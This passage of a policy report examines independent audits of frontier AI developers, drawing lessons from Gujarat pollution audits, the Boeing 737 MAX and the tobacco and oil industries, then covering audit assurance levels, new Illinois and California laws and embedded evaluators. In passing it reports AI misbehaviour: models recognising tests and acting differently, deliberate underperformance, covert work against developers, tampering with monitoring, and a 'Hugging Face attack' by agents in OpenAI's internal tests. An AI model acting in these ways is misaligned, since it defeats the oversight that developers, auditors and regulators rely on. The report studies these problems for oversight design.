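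The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mostly from less pollution. They warn that the effect might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the repeat checks began to collude with the auditors.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes further than letting companies hire their own inspectors. Under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization, it allows some of Boeing's employees, whom Boeing pays, to do certification work on the FAA's behalf. While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the vice president for safety and compliance at its commercial aircraft division was also the programme's lead administrator there.

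The FAA certified the first 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board.

Both crashes involved flight-control software called MCAS. The plane's larger engines had made it less stable in some situations, and MCAS compensated by pushing the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor, so a fault in that sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly while the pilots tried to pull up.

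The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes what Boeing failed to tell the FAA, airlines or pilots. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and described the result as catastrophic. A cockpit alert meant to warn of conflicting sensor readings did not work on most of the planes. Boeing also kept references to MCAS out of the material that pilots used.

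JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists a "culture of concealment" among the five main factors the committee identified. Another was conflicted representation, meaning that the employees who were supposed to act for the FAA also worked for Boeing. According to AirInsight (2020), some people inside Boeing had raised concerns about MCAS, but the company dismissed those concerns or did too little about them.

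The committee's Democratic staff, who wrote the report, attributed the FAA's weak oversight to regulatory capture. They may be right, though Carpenter and Moss would want evidence of intent. The concealment suggests that a lack of facts also led the FAA to make some bad decisions. A regulator that delegates inspection can fail this way even if its officials are determined to be strict.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the rules. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure took this as proof that the rules were defective. An audit under the White House accord uses the company's own controls as its standard, so it could miss a similar defect in those controls.

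In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more of the information it needs to supervise delegated work. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of systems that can act without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the individual employees who work on its behalf at large manufacturers, and it must review the assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates certain findings about critical systems.

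The committee's investigation shows how hard it can be to reconstruct what a company knew. It took 18 months, two dozen official interviews and an estimated 600,000 pages of records from Boeing, the FAA, airlines and others. Whistleblowers also came forward.

### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Companies can also mislead the public about research that no regulator asked them to do. Bommasani and colleagues cite the tobacco and fossil fuel industries to argue that governments should verify what AI companies say about risk.

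Tobacco companies' own studies confirmed that smoking was harmful. In 1954 manufacturers paid for public statements that emphasised uncertainty, while privately funding research that supported the link between tobacco and disease. "Doubt is our product," one executive explained. The companies also lobbied to keep the first compulsory warning on cigarette packets, in 1966, to a single line. Lawsuits eventually exposed much of their internal evidence. In a 1998 settlement, the four largest companies agreed to pay an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

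Oil companies had early warning of climate change. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute, their trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to higher temperatures and melting ice caps. ExxonMobil researchers later modelled global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, but the company publicly described such projections as uncertain or speculative. An engineer told the institute's task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks.

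Some people who commented on a draft of the California report objected to comparing AI companies with the tobacco and oil industries. They argued that AI companies have been more cooperative, because they publish system cards and safety frameworks, release some models openly and invite outsiders to attack their systems. Bommasani and colleagues had written that they did not mean to suggest AI companies shared those industries' motives. They thought it was too early to tell whether the companies' actions would match their public statements.

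The objection fairly describes how AI companies have behaved so far. OpenAI published its own staff's advice not to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face attack, whereas tobacco companies gave up much of their evidence only under legal pressure. Tobacco and oil are also extreme examples, chosen because the companies deceived people, so they cannot show how often companies in general are deceptive.

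Even an honest company's claims need checking, and in one respect this was easier with tobacco and oil than it is with AI. Doctors could study smokers, and scientists could measure carbon dioxide, without asking the companies. Researchers usually cannot test an unreleased AI model unless its developer agrees.

| Case | Who makes the assessment | Who can check it, and with what access | What follows if it is false or the result is bad |
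|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual system | An auditor whom the plant chooses and pays | The regulator, which gives most reports only a formal review | On paper, the auditor loses its certificate and the plant faces a fine or closure |
| Gujarat, reformed system | An auditor whom the researchers assign and pay from a central pool | Engineering colleges, with unannounced visits | Lower pay for inaccurate auditors in the second year; the regulator can punish the plant |
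| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing, partly through employees acting for the FAA | The FAA, with information that Boeing supplies | The FAA can refuse certification; in this case it grounded the plane after two crashes |
| Tobacco and fossil fuels | The companies' own researchers | Independent scientists, without the companies' internal findings | Lawsuits, mostly decades later |

### Why AI is harder to audit than a chimney

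Gujarat's auditors had to compare pollution with a fixed limit, and the colleges repeated their readings using the same technology and procedures. A large, consistent gap between the two sets of readings was therefore good evidence of false reporting.

Tests for dangerous AI behaviour are much less settled. OpenAI's and UK AISI's tests, for example, ranked Astra and its predecessor in opposite orders. A bonus for matching a second tester's result would be unfair to an honest auditor who had used a different test. If both used the same bad test, the bonus would reward them for making the same mistake.

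Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that AI lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Brundage and colleagues, who propose designs for AI audits, say that the levels of assurance needed to rule out serious deception by a company are not yet feasible.

Surprise visits would also be less effective for AI. Gujarat's plants knew when the auditor was coming and could turn on their pollution controls for the day, which is one reason to make repeat checks unannounced. But an AI model might recognise a test from its contents and behave differently even if nobody had warned the developer.

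Random assignment would also be harder to arrange for AI. Gujarat had dozens of certified audit firms, and more wanted to join the reformed system than it could use. Qualified AI evaluators are scarcer, and they would need time to learn how a developer's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that in complex fields such as financial auditing, it may be better to assign an auditor to a company for longer than a year.

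A second auditor could confirm the answers to some questions about an AI company, such as whether it ran a promised test, kept its monitoring on or stopped a run after an alert. The evidence from Gujarat applies best to these questions, and less well to whether a model is safe.

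## Proposals and laws for independent audits of AI companies

Testing a model shows how it behaves under certain conditions, but not whether the developer kept its monitoring on, protected the model from theft or overruled staff who wanted to delay a release. An audit of the developer would examine those things too. By the end of 2026, Illinois had made such audits mandatory from 2028, California had passed laws about who may perform them, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let outsiders work inside their offices.

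### What an auditor would examine

Brundage and colleagues set out the most detailed proposal in January 2026. Under it, an auditor would verify a company's claims, such as how much computing power it used to train a model, and evaluate its practices against a standard, which could be a law, an industry norm or the company's own policy.

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft or tampering, and harm from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act leave out the last kind. The researchers compared their list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered all of them except cases that involved other types of AI, such as self-driving cars, or did little harm.

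The auditor would also check how the company had used its computing hardware, because a large amount of unaccounted-for computing power might have gone into an undisclosed model.

Brundage and colleagues worry most about an audit that is right about what it examined and wrong about the company. They describe four ways this can happen:

- The auditor examines the best-behaved model, while the company runs riskier versions internally or for particular customers.
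- The company changes the settings after the audit, for instance by loosening a filter or giving the model a new tool.
- Each part is safe by itself, but the parts are dangerous in combination.
- The public product is secure, but the company guards the model's weights poorly.

The Hugging Face attack illustrates the first problem, since it came from agents in OpenAI's internal tests. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught it, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. The point is correct, though Apollo has an interest in making it because it wants to do embedded evaluations.

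### Four levels of assurance

An audit can take three weeks or several years, and a reader needs to know which. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels:

| Level | Length and access | What a government could conclude | What the audit could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several versions of a model, and some internal documents | Testers found no sign that this system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between paperwork and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
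| 2: moderate | Months; some access to the model's internals, test logs, safety records and staff | The company's test results hold up, and it followed its release rules for this model | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
| 3: high | Several years; full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | The company has no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
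| 4: very high | Continuous; several separate teams, surprise inspections and checks on the chips | The company is keeping to agreed restrictions, even if it has tried to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

The researchers call their cost estimates very uncertain. Still, $1 million is about 0.005% of the yearly revenue Gallagher gave for Anthropic, so the cost is unlikely to stop a large developer from getting a level 2 audit.

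They recommend level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They consider METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk one of the first level 1 audits. Levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. Level 4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties, and governments might one day need it to check compliance with an agreement between the United States and China.

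Audits at levels 1 and 2 assume that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor. They can catch carelessness, and level 2 can catch a company that reports only its favourable results. The audits possible today would give only limited help to an official who suspected an AI developer of hiding facts from its regulator, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX.

Under the proposal, if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw a negative conclusion, as financial auditors do. Each audit would also list the conditions its findings depend on, such as the model version and its safety settings, and the findings would expire automatically if these changed.

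### Checking one claim about biological risk

Suppose a developer's system card states that a new model is below the company's threshold for biological risk, meaning that it would not substantially help someone make a biological weapon. Using the methods that Brundage and colleagues describe, an auditor would need to confirm roughly the following:

1. **The threshold.** The company wrote it down before testing, and made it specific enough that a result could cross it.
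2. **The model.** Customers are getting the version that the company tested. The auditor can check this by comparing statistical patterns in the outputs of the two.
3. **The tests.** They measure the danger in question. A model that does well in a virology exam may or may not be able to rescue a novice's failed experiment.
4. **The effort.** The testers removed the safeguards and gave the model suitable tools, enough computing power and several attempts. The auditor also looks for signs that the model underperformed on purpose.
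5. **The full results.** The company reported every relevant test. The auditor compares the system card with the test logs and asks the staff who ran the tests whether anything is missing.
6. **A second result.** The auditor repeats some of the company's tests and adds questions that the company has never seen.
7. **The decision.** Internal records show who judged the model to be below the threshold and whether anyone disagreed.
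8. **Other versions.** The company is not using or supplying a more dangerous version of the model.

A level 1 auditor could read the threshold and run some new tests in a few weeks, but would have to take much of the rest on trust. Comparing the card with the logs requires a level 2 audit. That comparison could reveal the bad hacking result that the developer left out in the earlier hypothetical case, but only if the company handed over complete logs. Only a level 3 auditor could say much about every other version.

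Even if all eight checks succeeded, the auditor would have confirmed only that the model is below the company's threshold, not that the company set the threshold at the right level. The public would also have to trust the auditor more than usual, because the test questions and answers may be too dangerous to publish.

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after the review.

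### Compulsory audits in Illinois

Illinois enacted SB 315 in the summer of 2026, after its House of Representatives passed the bill by 110 votes to none. Like the laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Only the Illinois law also requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Large developers must be audited every year from 1 January 2028 or from 90 days after they first qualify as large, whichever is later.

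The developer chooses and hires the auditor. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says the auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. The auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, according to a summary by the technology vendor Carahsoft. The law firm Wilson Sonsini says the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents.

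The auditor's report must state whether the developer complied and recommend improvements, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Carahsoft's summary says the developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days and send them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. This improves on the White House accord, which doesn't require an auditor's findings to go beyond the company's board.

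The Illinois law might have helped settle the dispute over whether OpenAI followed its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. An auditor with access to OpenAI's internal documents would have had to state in writing whether it had complied. But an annual audit could have come months after the release.

The audit would also have measured OpenAI against a framework that OpenAI wrote. The law firm Skadden says the audit covers all of the developer's obligations under the law and its internal controls, while two other firms, DLA Piper and Wilson Sonsini, describe an audit of the framework requirements. On either reading, a developer can make its audit easier by writing a vaguer framework. According to a fourth firm, Latham & Watkins, the auditor also only has to decide whether the developer has "substantially complied", so it could excuse some lapses.

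### Approved auditors in California

California took the opposite approach. Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring any developer to hire one.

SB 813, whose text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a category of approved auditors called independent verification organisations. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for approving them and procedures for suspending them or withdrawing approval. Grounds for either include conflicts of interest, false statements in audit reports and cybersecurity lapses. An approved organisation must report each year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

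These organisations can accept market-rate payment from the companies they assess, as long as it doesn't depend on the result. That rule would not have prevented the problem in Gujarat, where auditors had reason to please the plants because they wanted to be hired again.

The agency must also consult working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so companies will help shape the criteria for their own auditors. An earlier version of the bill would have created a new state commission on AI safety, according to California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), but the final law gives the work to an existing agency.

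The law gives developers a reason to hire an approved organisation, and perhaps to look for a lenient one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that met the state's standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer can use the audit to argue that it took care, but can still be held liable. The law creates no liability merely for failing to meet one of the state's audit standards.

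The other law, AB 1405, applies to anyone who audits whether an AI system's controls satisfy California law. From 1 January 2029, auditors must register before they sell or perform such an audit, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Members of the public will be able to report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the attorney general. Auditors cannot negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. The digest of an earlier version listed a stronger rule that banned them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

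The agency estimated that running the scheme in the July 2025 version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). The upper figure equals CAISI's annual budget.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic with the same access as an employee, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators in this position can follow a model through training and talk to the people who make decisions about it, which outside testers usually cannot do.

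Anthropic moved first, announcing on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR this kind of access. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Reuters also reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and that METR can publicly object to a redaction.

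Those terms were apparently hard to agree on. Earlier the same week, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators published because they feared losing trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had since become more open.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their tasks are narrower:

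- **Apollo Research** will send six people for four months to study whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- **METR** will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI missed in its largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model learns from rewards. It also plans to assess the company's monitoring.
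- **Transluce**, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.
- **Goodfire**, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the programme fell short of Altman's promise. The terms support him, since Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved, though it can suggest others. That restriction would make it hard for Apollo to learn what the company is worried about. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the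 evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It has agreed not to withhold information because it is unfavourable, but can do so for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

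Employees may be reluctant to talk anyway. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to a CNBC report in Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak.

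California sued OpenAI in the same week as the company's announcement. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta's figure is an allegation, but it is far higher than the number of incidents that OpenAI had publicised, which suggests that an insider might find much that the company has not made public.

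METR's work at Anthropic had clearly begun by December. Apollo's announcement about OpenAI gave no start date.

| | Illinois, SB 315 | California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | The developer | The developer, if it wants an audit | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who approves or removes it | The law sets requirements for competence and independence | A state agency | No public body | No public body |
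| What it can see | Everything reasonably necessary for the audit | Whatever the developer agrees to | Most of what Anthropic's risk teams see | Agreed models, periods and staff |
| Who sees the findings | The state and the attorney general; the public gets a redacted report | The client; the state gets a yearly report on the auditor's methods | The public, with narrow redactions | The public, with redactions |
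| What follows from a bad result | Recommendations, and the attorney general learns of it | The audit can count as evidence in a lawsuit | Publicity | Publicity |

### Too few auditors and no agreed standards

The trade group CCIA opposed the Illinois bill, arguing that no credible system of independent AI auditing exists yet, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026). The first embedded teams give this argument some support. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier lab. He predicts that the METR team will spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents, and he notes that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

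Brundage and colleagues suggest combining skills from several organisations. A lead auditor could hire security testers, accountants, lawyers and biologists for parts of the work while taking responsibility for the whole. The Illinois law applies only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, so a few auditors should be enough at first. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model. The law addresses this by creating a legal duty that guarantees auditors some customers, and few people would build an audit firm without that assurance.

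The lack of standards is a stronger objection. Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called AB 1405 premature for this reason and warned that a register without clear standards would create distrust. A supporter replied that business could not function without audited accounts, according to Citizen Portal. But accountants have detailed rules to audit against, while Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that frontier AI has no universally accepted criteria. Illinois tells auditors to follow generally accepted standards, which the field has not yet written.

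An auditor can still check whether a company did what it claimed, so these audits could probably start on time in Illinois. Audits of whether a model is safe enough will take longer. Evaluators have begun to write standards for their own conduct, including AEF-1, which covers access, independence and the disclosure of conflicts of interest.

### Money, staff and political trust

Auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients have missed major frauds, and Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as warnings. Financial audit firms often aim to get no more than 10% or 15% of their fees from any one client. AI auditors may struggle to stay within that limit because there are so few frontier developers.

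The researchers therefore wanted progress by the end of 2026 towards a system in which developers do not pay their auditors directly, but SB 813 permits direct payment. Anthropic wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that independent evaluation has no settled funding system.

In that partnership, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for evaluation, which could do a lot to ease the shortage of evaluators. But the two companies already run a joint business group, and Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators published an open letter against this arrangement, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the developer.

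Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire refused. The refusal is to Goodfire's credit, but a company may find it hard to assess a possible buyer impartially.

Many individual experts also have ties to AI companies through shares they own, and excluding them all could leave too few people to do the work. Brundage and colleagues would forbid lead auditors to own shares in a company they audit but let other experts take part if they disclosed their holdings. Someone who had recently left a developer could handle a narrow technical task under a lead auditor without such ties.

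A wider choice of auditors would help with a separate problem, the Trump administration's distrust of evaluators with ties to effective altruism. An official who distrusts METR might accept an accounting firm's report, and two auditors with opposite sympathies who reached the same conclusion would be more convincing than either alone. Brundage and colleagues also want a public body to approve auditors' standards and punish bad work. This could reassure officials, but it would give them power to exclude evaluators whose politics they dislike.

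### Secrets and undeserved credit

Developers fear that auditors will leak trade secrets or help someone steal a model. Companies discussing a merger have similar fears, so they often have a small team examine the confidential records in an isolated "clean room" and keep that team out of decisions where the information would create a conflict. AI auditors could work on monitored computers at the developer's office, as METR's staff do at Anthropic.

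Some company secrets, such as how a company trained a model, are also evidence of risk. Letting auditors inspect them in a clean room doesn't settle whether they should be published. A government could let the auditor show the full report to a regulator and publish a shorter one. Illinois requires that officials and the public receive a redacted report, and gives only the auditor a right to the unredacted documents.

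An audit can also do harm by making a company look safer than it is. The public believes that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although the auditor has promised much less. Financial auditors call this the "expectations gap". An AI company could advertise a three-week level 1 audit as proof that its models are safe, or present it in a California court.

Brundage and colleagues want every report to state its level of assurance and list what the auditor could not examine. Apollo's right to explain the limits of its access at OpenAI is an early version of this. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that inspects auditors' work, like the one the United States created for financial auditors after Enron. California's agency will have part of that role, because it can suspend an approved auditor who misrepresents an audit. But SB 813 requires auditors to send the state a yearly account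 of their methods rather than the audits, so the agency will learn of a misleading report only if someone complains or it investigates.
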